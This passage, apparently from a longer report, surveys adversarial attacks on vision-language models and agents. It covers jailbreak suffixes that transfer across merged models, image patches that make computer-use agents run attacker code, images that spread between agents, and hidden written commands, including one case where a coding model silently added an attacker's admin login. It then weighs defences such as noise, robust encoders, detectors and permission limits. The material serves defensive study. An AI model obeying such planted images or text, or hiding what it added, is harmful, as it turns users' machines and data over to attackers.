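where θ₀ is the base model, θ₁ and θ₂ are fine-tuned versions of it, and the numbers α set how much of each to include. Everything is measured from the same base, so merges with modest values of α stay fairly close to it.

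Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, tested whether one jailbreak could work on many merges, which are models made by combining fine-tuned versions of a base model. They fine-tuned five versions of each of six base models on different tasks. For each base model, they searched for a piece of text that worked on merges of three versions, then tried it on merges of the other two. It succeeded 61 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the base model. A well-known older attack, made using only the base model, succeeded 11 to 24 percent of the time. Success was much lower on merges from a different base model.

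The merged models were much easier to jailbreak this way than the separate fine-tuned versions, even though they refused every harmful request when there was no attack. Someone could therefore merge versions that each seem safe, check that the result still refuses harmful requests, and end up with a more vulnerable model.

### Compressed copies

Many local users run compressed copies of models. Qwen publishes an 8-bit version of Qwen3-VL-8B, the model Schlarmann and Hein used to make the GameStop images.

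Compression usually makes only a small change to each parameter it applies to. A simple 8-bit scheme rounds each one to the nearest of 255 evenly spaced values, which moves it by at most 0.4 percent of the largest parameter. A simple 4-bit scheme has only 15 values, so the error can reach about 7 percent. These errors have no common direction, so they should partly cancel out, whereas fine-tuning pushes the parameters towards new behaviour.

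Zhe and colleagues found that compression hardly affected their text attack. Across models merged by six methods, the attack succeeded 58 to 68 percent of the time at 16 bits, 57 to 67 percent at 8 bits and 59 to 69 percent at 4 bits. Rounding from compression might disrupt attacks that use faint changes to an image more than it disrupts text attacks, although some compressed releases leave the vision encoder at full precision.

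### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained while the base model's own parameters stay unchanged. In the most common kind, a large table of parameters W becomes W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together might hold 131,000, or 0.8 percent as many.

Adapters can be added to a model that has already been fine-tuned. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL Active Learning Models for Jawi OCR* offers adapters that help SEA-LION, itself a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL, read Jawi, an Arabic-based script used for Malay. The results for ordinary fine-tuning are too mixed to show whether adversarial images made for Qwen3-VL would still work once such an adapter is added. It is reasonable to expect that many would, particularly if the adapter leaves the image encoder unchanged, but even a small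 adapter can alter a model's behaviour a great deal.

### How many models share a base

If most fine-tuned versions descend from a few base models, an attacker needs to study only those few. Tan and colleagues write that different organisations can build a large and growing collection of models from a single base, and Zhe and colleagues note that Hugging Face hosts many merged models. Neither statement establishes what share of all models comes from the most popular bases. SentinelLABS's survey of exposed Ollama servers also suggests concentration, but most of the models it counted can't read images.

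A count of models would still be a poor measure of how many people one image could reach, because some versions have thousands of users and others have almost none. The SEA-LION page showed about 10,000 downloads in a month.

A public model's base is often easy to identify. Hugging Face pages can include a "model tree" that lists it, and SEA-LION's lists Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. An attacker can use this information to choose which base model to design an adversarial image for, and others could use it to warn the makers of affected versions. Private models don't appear there, though a company may name the base in its marketing or licence notices.

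Model families also move to newer base models. AI Singapore's *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, for example, is built on Qwen3.6-27B. If the poor transfer from Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL is typical, images made on Qwen3-VL will probably have little effect on people who switch to the new version, but they could still work against anyone who keeps the old one.

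## How a published image could cause harm on a user's machine

An altered image on a website can't harm anyone until a person or an agent finds it, even if it works on a popular model and all its fine-tuned versions. The attacker's pattern must then survive any resizing and compression, and the image must reach a model that it affects. Finally, someone has to believe the model's output, or software has to act on it. If any step fails, the image causes no harm, so an attack that almost always works in a laboratory may still harm few people.

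### From posting to harm

An attacker can choose a picture that people are likely to show to a model. Schlarmann and Hein used pictures of striking but little-known landmarks because someone who sees one online may want to ask where it is. An agent that browses by taking screenshots processes every advertisement and stranger's post on the page, so the user doesn't have to choose to share the image. Images can also reach a model through PDF files, desktop wallpapers and shared code.

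Software usually changes an image before it reaches the model. Many websites shrink and recompress uploaded images, and the user's software may shrink them again for the model. Suppose a program halves a picture's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. An adversarial pattern that changes those four pixels in unrelated directions keeps only about half its strength, because the changes partly cancel, while one that changes all four the same way keeps its full strength. Coarse patterns therefore survive shrinking better, but they are easier to see.

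In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested images designed to spread from one AI agent to another. They resized and flipped the images at random and applied JPEG compression half the time. The images still took over about 90 percent of the agents. However, the researchers had prepared the images for these changes and altered them more than usual, either changing pixel values by up to 32 out of 255 or freely altering a border 16 pixels wide.

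### Bad advice and harmful actions

A hijacked chatbot does harm only if a person acts on its output. If it recommends GameStop shares, the user has to trust the advice, have money to invest and not check elsewhere before any harm is done. When an agent is hijacked, software may carry out its output within seconds, before anyone has read it.

Forcepoint, a security company, draws the same distinction for written commands on web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes a Forcepoint researcher who called a browser AI "low-risk" if it can only summarise. That seems right for most summaries, but less so for questions about medicines, money or voting, where people may ask a model because they can't easily check the answer.

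Agents also differ in how much harm they can do. One that asks before each action gives the user a chance to block a harmful one. A coding assistant falls between a chatbot and a fully independent agent, because it changes files by itself but a programmer may read the changes before running them.

### Malicious Image Patches

Agents that operate a whole computer have some of the widest powers. In *MIP against Agent* (2025), Aichberger, Paren and colleagues attacked such agents in Windows Agent Arena, a test environment where agents carry out everyday tasks on a Windows computer. At each step, the agent takes a screenshot, and a program called a screen parser draws numbered boxes around the buttons and icons and lists them as text. A vision-language model then reads the marked screenshot, the list and the user's request, and writes the agent's next actions as code, which the computer runs.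 Under the standard instructions, the model has the user's "full and complete permission" to run any code the task needs.

An attacker can rarely alter a whole screen, so the researchers altered only one region, which they call a Malicious Image Patch. They put some patches in the middle of a desktop wallpaper and others in a post on the social network Bluesky. Each patch covered about a seventh of the screen. Each pixel's colour values could change by up to 25 steps out of 255, about three times the limit of 8 common in other studies, but the changes to the wallpaper faded towards the corners of the patch.

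The search looks for a change δ, limited to the patch, that makes

L(M(q(s + δ), t), y)

as small as possible. Here s is the marked screenshot, q the resizing step, t all the text the model receives, and y the attacker's complete program. One program, 33 tokens long, was meant to overload the computer's memory. The other, of 52 tokens, opened a pornographic website. Gradients can't pass through the screen parser, so the researchers ran it first, altered the marked screenshot, and checked regularly that the patch had not changed the parser's boxes.

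The researchers first made each patch for one request on one screen, then made "universal" patches using every combination of 12 requests and 12 screens. The table shows how often the model wrote the attacker's program exactly. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one.

| Test | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-screen patch, same request and screen | 100% | 100% |
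| Single-screen patch, new requests, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| Single-screen patch, same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Universal patch, new requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| Universal patch, new requests and screens, different parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Universal patch met partway through a task, new screens | 42–67% | 38–45% |
| Patch made for three models, tested on those three with new requests and screens | 100% | 93–96% |
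| The same patch on a fourth model | 0% | 0% |

A patch made for one screen failed when the rest of the screen changed, so it would be almost useless to someone posting to strangers. Universal patches solved this problem, but the search for a universal wallpaper patch needed 20,000 steps, compared with 600 for a single-screen one.

Randomness lowers the attack's success rate because one wrong token counts as a failure. The search stopped once every token of the program had a probability above 99 percent. If each were exactly 99 percent, a model at temperature 1 would write all 52 tokens correctly only about 59 percent of the time. Randomness also hurts the agent's ordinary work. The agent failed to reach Bluesky in four out of five runs at temperature 1 when asked to summarise the latest posts there. People who want a reliable agent will probably choose a low temperature, which also makes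 the attack more reliable.

In the test with several models, the researchers made one patch for three models in Meta's Llama 3.2 family, which took about 74,000 steps, and then tried it on a fourth, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision. The patch never worked on the fourth model, although it made that model slightly more likely to output the attacker's program. One of the three models was a fine-tuned version of the fourth, so this is further evidence that a patch made for one model doesn't always work on a closely related one.

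The tests also simplified some steps of the chain. The researchers assumed that the altered post came first in the feed and that no icons covered the patch on the desktop. They accounted for resizing but didn't test recompression, which they mention only as a possible defence. They scored the program the model wrote rather than the damage it caused. The Llama 3.2 models also date from 2024. The results therefore show that a posted image can take over a computer-using agent under favourable conditions, but not how often this would happen on Bluesky.

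Aichberger and colleagues reply that an attacker doesn't need a high success rate. If hundreds of millions of people used such agents, an attack that succeeded once in a million would still compromise hundreds of machines.

### Spread from one agent to another

A hijacked agent might also pass the image on. Aichberger and colleagues suggest that an agent could be made to share the post that hijacked it, so that other people's agents see it too, but they didn't test this. Gu and colleagues simulated spread between agents in a much simpler setting.

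The agents chatted in random pairs. In each round, half the agents asked a question and the other half answered. The questioner picked a picture from its album of recent images and sent it with the question, and the answerer saved it to its own album. The attacker's image had to get picked whenever it was in the questioner's album and make both the questioner and the answerer write the attacker's sentence.

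If c is the share of agents that carry the image, it changes at the rate

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

β is the chance that a carrier asking a question passes the image to an agent without it, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, for instance because newer pictures push it out of the album. When few agents carry the image, it spreads if β is more than 2γ and dies out otherwise. The 2 appears because agents ask the questions in only half their chats. If the image spreads, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β at 0.8, three-quarters of the agents end up with the image if γ is 0.1, and none do if γ is 0.4 or more.

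In the largest simulation, of about a million agents, almost all had written the attacker's sentence after 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's summary describes putting the image in a single agent's memory, but the researchers started this run with 1,024 carriers to save computation. By their formula, starting with one carrier would add only about 14 rounds if every attempt to pass the image on succeeded. Smaller runs of 256 agents did start with one carrier, and the image reached nearly all of them within 24 rounds.

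Other assumptions matter more. Every agent ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5, and the same image-search tool, and the attacker had the weights of both. In a run where half the agents used a different model, InstructBLIP, the image again reached almost every agent, but the researchers had built it using both models. Any agent could meet any other, agents sent each other pictures in every chat, and no person or filter intervened. When agents had room in memory for ten pictures, about 85 percent were writing the attacker's sentence in round 16, compared with 44 percent when they had room for two.

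Few people run local agents that chat with random strangers, so the simulation is weak evidence about the risk to home computers today. It is closer to a company that runs many copies of one model and lets them share files. The agents also wrote a harmful command when the attacker chose it as the target output, but the command called a dummy function that only printed a message.

### An exposure estimate

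Nobody has measured how many machines one posted image could harm. The estimate below uses invented numbers to show how the steps combine. Each share applies to the cases that remain after the previous step.

| Step | Invented share | Cases left | Final total if this share were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see the image | – | 1,000,000 | – |
| A local model reads it | 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| The model belongs to the affected family | 30% | 3,000 | 300 |
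| The image transfers to that version | 60% | 1,800 | 150 |
| The pattern survives re-encoding | 50% | 900 | 180 |
| The model has the power to act | 10% | 90 | 900 |

The attack ends in a harmful action in 90 cases. In another 810, the model produces the attacker's output but can't act on it, so any harm depends on whether the user believes it.

Doubling any of the shares doubles the total, but some have more room to grow than others. Perfect transfer would add only 60 cases, while having a local model process every copy of the image would make the total a hundred times as high. The most important factor for a mass campaign is therefore how many local models process the image. An attacker can increase this number by posting more pictures or putting them where agents browse. If more people start using local agents, the number will also rise without any effort from attackers, and the share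 of models that can act may rise too.

An attacker who targets a specific person, by contrast, can email the original image file, which may avoid re-encoding, and may already know which base model the person's company uses and what its agent is allowed to do. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the agent opens the file and, as before, a 60 percent chance that the attack transfers to the target's model. The attack then succeeds 48 percent of the time. Transfer is now the main uncertainty, but if the target runs an unmodified public model, the attacker can test the image on an identical copy and raise the chance of success to nearly 80 percent.

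The total of 90 is very uncertain. If every share could be three times too high or too low, with none above 100 percent, the total could be anywhere from less than one case to about 8,100. Some steps also succeed or fail for everyone at once. A website usually re-encodes an upload in the same few ways for all its visitors, so a 50 percent chance of surviving re-encoding could mean 180 cases for one image and none for another.

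### Writing the command in the picture

The main objection to worrying about invisible changes is that an attacker can write the command in the image as text. This takes only an ordinary image editor, while Aichberger and colleagues used a machine with eight data-centre graphics chips to make their invisible changes. Written commands also work on many closed models.

*Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes an attack that the security company DeepKeep calls InkJect. An attacker hides instructions in an image in a public code repository, for example as white text on a white background. When a programmer asks a model to build something based on that repository, the model reads the image and follows the instructions. In one test, the programmer asked for a simple information page. The model also added a member login system with an administrator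 account that the attacker could use, without mentioning it.

DeepKeep also found that slanting or distorting the text hid it from text-recognition software, though the models could still read it. This weakens the usual argument that a filter can catch written commands. The company, which has a commercial interest in the problem, shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rates. It names only hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its account doesn't show whether the attack works on local models.

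Most attackers would probably do better with text, but invisible changes to an image have some advantages for an attacker who knows which model the victim runs. They usually leave no words for a filter to find, and they may still work on a model that has learned to refuse written instructions.

Invisible changes can also give the attacker more exact control. Aichberger and colleagues put the whole program into the patch because, in their experience, agents steered more indirectly often failed to write a working one. In tests by Gu and colleagues, faint changes to an image took over nearly all the agents, while instructions written in the image took over none. That advantage has probably shrunk, since they tested LLaVA-1.5, an old model, and newer ones are much better at reading text in pictures.

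An attacker can also combine the two methods. Aichberger and colleagues point out that a patch could send an agent to a website the attacker controls, where the page can contain both written instructions and other altered images.

### Evidence from outside research

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an invisibly altered image hijacking someone's model outside research. Attackers hide written commands for AI in real websites and emails, but there is little evidence that these commands work.

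The broadest search, published by Google in April 2026, used a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Google searched the text for phrases typical of hidden commands, filtered the results with its Gemini model, and then had people check them. Most of the commands were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or efforts to keep AI away from a site. A few tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but Google found them crude. The number of malicious commands rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

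Some attempts are clearly criminal. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case of this working on a real ad-checking system. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. In October, the security company Barracuda described phishing emails written to manipulate both recipients and their AI assistants, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also building tools for such attacks.

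The lack of confirmed cases with altered images is only weak evidence that none have happened. Google searched text and left out most social media, so it would have missed an altered photograph on Bluesky. A local model sends no reports to anyone, and a user who gets a bad stock tip has little reason to suspect a holiday picture from twenty questions earlier.

Still, such attacks are probably rare for now. Google found few signs that attackers were using published methods for stealing data with written commands, even though those are easier to carry out than attacks with altered images. Users are more likely to notice an image attack that makes an agent delete files or open strange websites than one that makes a chatbot recommend the wrong phone.

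## Defences that a local operator can run

Most published defences that a local operator can use try to keep an image from fooling the model. They alter the image before the model processes it, use a vision encoder that is harder to mislead, or look for adversarial images and block them. Other defences limit the damage the model can do if an image fools it. These are more dependable because they work however the attacker made the image.

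### Changing the image first

The easiest defence is to alter every incoming image slightly, which may disrupt the attacker's pattern. An operator can add random noise, blur the image, shrink it or resave it as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail. Each takes a few lines of code and runs in a fraction of a second.

Bailey and colleagues tested their fixed-string images for LLaVA under increasing random noise in each colour value and, separately, increasing JPEG compression. Fainter changes stopped working at lower noise levels, while the moving patches kept working even under heavy noise or compression. The researchers suspect that visible shapes in these patches, such as letters, cause the hijack. Noise and compression leave such shapes intact. The tests were preliminary and used few prompts.

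Noise can help because an attacked image seems to sit at an unstable point in a real network. It wouldn't help in the earlier example of a model that adds up weighted pixels, because the noise would mostly cancel out and the attacker's changes would still raise the score by 3.1. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared LLaVA's internal descriptions of attacked pictures with its descriptions of the originals. The similarity was 0.53 without noise and rose to 0.71 as they added more. Noise hardly changed the descriptions of ordinary pictures.

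In tests by Malik and colleagues, adding noise raised LLaVA's performance on attacked images from almost nothing to about the level of models with specially trained encoders. The improvement held even when the attacker expected noise and averaged over many noisy copies, but they say it does not hold against an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

Blurring removes fine patterns more directly. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, put a blur filter in front of CLIP and attacked it with pixel changes of up to 4 steps out of 255. On a set of pictures of everyday objects, the filter raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 57.5 percent and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 88.1 to 87.3 percent. On satellite pictures, accuracy under attack reached only 16.8 percent.

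Shrinking the input is probably the weakest of these defences, because most software resizes images anyway and attackers can plan for it, as Aichberger and colleagues did.

### Corrections that adapt to each image

Newer defences estimate how much correction an image needs. In *FPT-Noise*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) choose the noise strength separately for each image. They report that this raised CLIP's average accuracy under attack from 0.07 to 56.86 percent and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 1.1 points.

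*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) flips and rotates a picture to make five extra copies, then checks how CLIP's description changes. If all the copies shift the description in roughly the same direction, it treats the picture as attacked and moves the description further in that direction. Across 13 datasets, this raised accuracy under attack from 0.1 to 80.9 percent.

That figure is suspiciously high, because CLIP with the same defence identified only about 60 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. The attack apparently made pictures easier to recognise, probably because the attacker had used the correct label to push each picture away from it, and the defence recovered the label by reversing the push. Su and Balogh acknowledge that their method exploits a flaw in this sort of attack. They claim only "nontrivial" robustness against attackers who adapt to the defence. An attacker who wants the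 model to write a particular sentence pushes the picture towards that sentence, so reversing the push won't necessarily lead to the right answer.

Processing time varies widely between defences. On one graphics card, CLIP took 3.6 seconds to process 1,000 images with no defence, 18.4 seconds with ATAC, and 916 seconds with another method that adjusts the text prompts for each image. Even the slowest took less than a second per image, which someone asking about a single photograph would barely notice, but the delay would be a problem for an agent working through a large folder.

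*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that existing defences of this kind degrade sharply as attacks get stronger, and *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) found one popular method highly vulnerable when the attacker searches for longer. Most of this work tests whether CLIP can label a picture, not whether a complete vision-language model obeys a hidden command.

### Encoders trained on attacked images

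Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by including them in its training. For each picture x, question t and correct answer y, the software first finds the most damaging change δ within the budget, then adjusts the weights θ to cope with it. The aim is to make

the average of max L(M(x + δ, t), y), taking the maximum over allowed changes δ,

as small as possible by choosing θ. L is the loss again, but here a low loss means that the model gives the correct answer. The search for δ makes training much slower. The encoder in *Double Visual Defense* (2025), for example, went through three stages of training on a huge collection of web images. A local operator would have to download such an encoder ready-made.

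Malik and colleagues built versions of LLaVA-1.5 with various image encoders and attacked them by changing each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The attacker had the model's weights and aimed to cause any wrong output. The table gives one average over four datasets of questions about images and another over two captioning datasets, where captions are scored by their similarity to human-written ones.

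| Encoder in LLaVA | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 0% | 100.3 | 1.1 |
| FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images | 48.5% | 14.2% | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoder trained on attacked web images from the start | 51.9% | 25.9% | 96.1 | 41.6 |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained on attacked images | 49.4% | 30.2% | 92.1 | 43.5 |

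The best version's accuracy on unaltered pictures was about five percentage points lower than ordinary LLaVA's. Under attack, it still lost about two-fifths of its correct answers, while ordinary LLaVA lost all of them.

Causing any mistake is easier than forcing a chosen output, so these figures probably understate the protection against hijacks. In a smaller test with 25 pictures, attempts to force particular captions almost always worked on ordinary LLaVA and usually worked on the FARE version with changes of up to 8 steps. The two strongest versions largely resisted them. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), an earlier study, also found that encoders trained at large scale on attacked images kept out the attacker's text while still allowing good captions.

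An operator can't add this protection to every model. FARE can replace CLIP in a finished model because it stays close to CLIP's original output, but Malik and colleagues argue that this closeness limits its robustness. The stronger encoders need a newly trained connector and language model. When Malik and colleagues tried adversarial training on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP instead of a robust encoder, accuracy on unaltered questions fell from 54.5 to 36.5 percent and accuracy under attack stayed at zero. LLaVA-1.5 is several years old, so the results may not hold for the models people now download.

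R-Adapt, a method by Nie and colleagues, requires less training than FARE. They found that most of FARE's robustness comes from its first layers, which filter out fine detail. R-Adapt leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, blurs the picture and steadies the output of an early layer by mixing in fixed values. Averaged over 16 datasets, a version tuned on 2,000 images scored 67.0 percent on unaltered pictures and 57.2 percent under attack. FARE, trained on 1.28 million images, scored 56.2 and 52.8 percent.

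R-Adapt was also tested on LLaVA, using pictures with changes of up to 16 steps intended to make the model misidentify an object. LLaVA answered 22.6 percent of questions correctly with no defence and 79.4 percent with the strongest version of R-Adapt. That version lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than 2 percentage points.

Figures like these are hard to compare across studies. Su and Balogh also tested FARE against changes of up to 4 steps, but its average accuracy under attack was 4.1 percent, not 52.8 percent. They used different datasets and perhaps a smaller or less heavily trained version of the encoder. An operator choosing a robust encoder therefore needs to check which version the researchers tested.

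### Guarantees for small changes

Randomised smoothing is the main defence that comes with a proof. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original barely alters the overall mix of noisy copies, so it can't shift the vote much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability p, no change smaller than

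R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, so R grows as the vote becomes more one-sided. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value.

Voting requires repeated answers, but language models rarely write the same sentence twice. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by using a second model to sort the answers into groups, such as harmful and harmless. They tested this on LLaVA 1.6 with harmful requests. On four data-centre graphics chips, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38. They could give no guarantee for one request because the model's answers were mostly harmful.

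The guarantee covers only tiny changes. Seferis and colleagues set σ to 0.5, where colour values normally run from 0 to 1. If all 100 copies agree, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9 percent confidence, so R is about 0.75. An attacker who moves every colour value in a 336 by 336 picture by 8 steps out of 255 makes a total change of about 18. A total change of 0.75, spread evenly over the same picture, moves each value by only a third of a step. Even if 10,000 copies all agreed, the guarantee would cover only about 0.7 of a step per value. Noise this strong would also make small print unreadable.

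*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for filters that judge a picture and its text together. The guarantee covers attackers who change a few words as well as the image. The paper also shows that separate guarantees for image and text can't simply be combined. Covering both matters more for jailbreaks than for hijacks, because a hijacker usually can't change what the user types.

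For now, smoothing is most useful when a model chooses from a short list, such as "approve" or "refer to a person", and the operator can wait a few seconds.

### Detectors and guard models

A detector is meant to flag altered images and leave the rest unchanged. To do this, *ReACT-CLIP* relies partly on the finding that CLIP's predictions hardly change when an ordinary picture is shifted slightly, but vary more when the picture has been attacked. *VALD* (2026) describes a detector that checks images in several stages. It was tested only on three common attacks in their standard form, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attack aimed at the detector.

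The tests of *VLMShield* (2026), a separate detector that screens what goes into a vision-language model, did include such attacks. The attacker looks for an image that makes

(1 − λ) × L(attack) + λ × L(evade)

as small as possible. The first loss measures how far the model is from doing what the attacker wants, and the second how far the detector is from passing the image. Raising λ makes the image harder to detect but may weaken the attack, so even a detector that attackers can evade may make their work harder.

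A detector does better if it can check the image against something the attacker can't alter. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a detector that compares what the model sees of a robot in the camera image with readings from the robot's own sensors. Even an attack that took full account of the detector had difficulty getting past it. Software can similarly check an invoice against the original order, though a holiday photograph has no such record to check against.

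False alarms are a problem for any detector when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of altered images and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary ones. If one image in 10,000 is malicious, the detector will raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it catches. People will soon stop looking at the warnings. It would be better for the software to respond automatically in a harmless way, such as turning off the model's tools for the flagged image.

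A guard model is a separate AI model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (2025) reports that the image version of Llama Guard let through pictures carrying hidden instructions, because such guards look for violent or explicit content. A guard that reads images may also be vulnerable to the same altered picture as the main model, especially if the two share an encoder.

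A guard that reads only the user's request and the model's output avoids this weakness because it never processes the attacker's image. It can block an email to an unknown address when the user only asked where a bridge is. It will probably miss a recommendation to buy GameStop shares when the user asked which stock to buy, because that answer fits the question.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

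A defence that stops every existing attack may still fail against new ones. Many of the defences that Athalye and others studied in 2018 had only hidden the gradient, the set of slopes an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. For example, if a program rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the model. Every slope the attacker calculates is then zero, so the search fails and the model looks secure. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating slopes and apply it only when checking the result, which makes the search work again.

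*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for the majority. The paper tested defences against text attacks, but image defences deserve at least as much suspicion. It notes that automatic searches for attacks have worked much better on images than on text.

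Researchers still test many image defences only against attackers who don't know about them. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) states that its attacker has the public model but doesn't know about the defence, and calls this realistic. It is realistic when an operator privately adds an unusual filter to a downloaded model, but much less so when the defence comes with the model, because an attacker can download both. The default defences that most people will use therefore need the toughest testing.

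Using an unusual filter, or varying its settings at random, helps most against adversarial images posted publicly with no specific target, because their makers can't prepare for every possible set-up. It helps less against an attacker who targets one organisation and has time to learn its set-up.

Adding more filters may also help less than it seems. If three filters each miss 10 percent of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But that calculation doesn't hold when an attacker who knows about the filters searches for an image that passes all three.

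### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The agents that Aichberger and colleagues attacked ran whatever code the model wrote without checking it, so an image that changed the model's output could make the computer run the attacker's commands. Ordinary software can check each action before it happens, and an image can't change that software's rules.

To steal data by email, an attacker needs a model that reads material from strangers, has access to private data and can send messages, like the assistant that Bailey and colleagues describe. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft, so the operator can remove whichever one the task needs least.

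**Least privilege** means giving the model only the access its task requires. A program that sorts photographs needs to read one folder and move files within it. It doesn't need internet access or permission to delete anything. If an agent must send email, the operator can restrict it to addresses already in the address book. These limits mean the agent will sometimes fail at a reasonable request that nobody foresaw.

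**Confirmation** means a person approves important actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The software should show the actual recipient and attachment, not the model's description of them, because a hijacked model can generate a false description, such as "routine backup" for a theft. People who have to approve every click will stop reading the requests, so it is better to request approval rarely.

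**Separation** keeps untrusted images away from the model that has tools. One model, without tools, reads the image and fills in a form with a few fixed fields, such as a date, an amount and a category from a list. Ordinary software checks the format of each entry, and a second model, which has tools, receives only the form. The attacker can still falsify the amount but can't pass on a command, because no field has room for one. A free-text "notes" field would undo much of this protection.

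Delattre and colleagues mention related designs for text, which separate instructions from data or control what an agent may do with each piece of information. They caution that many defences against prompt injection weaken when attackers adapt. Separation is much more secure when ordinary software enforces it than when a model has only been trained to maintain it.

**Isolation** prevents the model from accessing private data while it processes an image from a stranger. The operator can start a new conversation for each image and clear the cache afterwards, so that an image can't affect later answers in the way Dobre and colleagues found. This makes the model less convenient to use, because it can't refer to earlier parts of the conversation.

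None of these limits prevents bad advice. A chatbot with no tools and no private data can still recommend the wrong medicine.

### A small clinic

A clinic might let patients email photographs of rashes, blood-pressure readings and hospital letters. A vision-language model on the clinic's own computer would read each image, file it and draft a reply. In the most convenient set-up, the model could also search every patient's record and send the replies itself.

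An attacker could send a photograph of a rash that makes the model email other patients' records to the attacker, or alter a hospital letter so that the model reads a painkiller dose of 10 milligrams as 40. Ye and colleagues list wrong diagnoses from manipulated medical images among the dangers of these models. A patient might also unknowingly forward a malicious picture from the internet.

The clinic could start by compressing each image and adding a little noise before the model processes it. This might disrupt a faint adversarial pattern in the rash photograph, but not a visible patch or a written command. It might also hide details of the rash, so the doctor should see the original.

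A robust encoder would make both attacks harder but would also cause mistakes. On questions about text in pictures, Malik and colleagues measured 42.9 percent accuracy for LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, 39.0 percent with the large-scale robust encoder and 31.0 percent with FARE. The clinic receives thousands of harmless letters and may never receive a malicious one, so the extra misreadings could do more harm than the attacks the encoder prevents. General test scores are also a poor guide to performance on medical pictures. On unaltered tissue slides with two possible answers, the best version of R-Adapt scored 52.4 percent, hardly better than guessing.

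Permission limits stop the theft more reliably. The rash photograph can still hijack the model that reads the images, but that model has no tools and no access to records, so it cannot read or send them. It fills in a form with the type of image, the date, any readings and whether the case looks urgent. Ordinary software files the image under the patient whose email address it came from. A member of staff writes or approves every reply.

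The false dose gets through because 40 is a valid number. The clinic can catch it only by comparing the form with the original letter, or by checking with the hospital if the patient has visibly changed the letter. It can run this check for every prescription and skip it for appointment dates.

A photograph of a dangerous mole, altered so that the model classifies it as harmless, would also pass every check on the form. The clinic could let the model move patients up the doctor's list but never down. An altered photograph could then waste the doctor's time, but it couldn't make a patient wait longer than they would have without the model.

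| Layer | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and noise | Some faint patterns | Visible patches, written commands, images made to survive it |
| Robust encoder | Many faint patterns | Larger changes, written commands |
| Detector | Some known attacks | Attacks designed to evade it |
| Guard on outputs | Actions that don't fit the request | Plausible false readings |
| Form with fixed fields | Commands passed to other software | False values in the right format |
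| No access to records or email | Theft of other patients' data | False values |
| Doctor checks the original image | Most misreadings that matter | Forged letters, and errors when the doctor is in a hurry |

The last three layers need no AI research and little computing power, but they take up staff time. A clinic that bought the model to save staff time will be tempted to drop the doctor's check first, even though that check is the only layer likely to catch a false dose.

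## What a developer can do before releasing the weights

A developer who builds a protection into the standard download protects more people than a clinic that sets up checks for its own patients, because the protection covers everyone who accepts the defaults, including people who have never heard of adversarial images. The developer also decides whether to publish the weights at all, and can't undo their publication.

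### From closed to fully open

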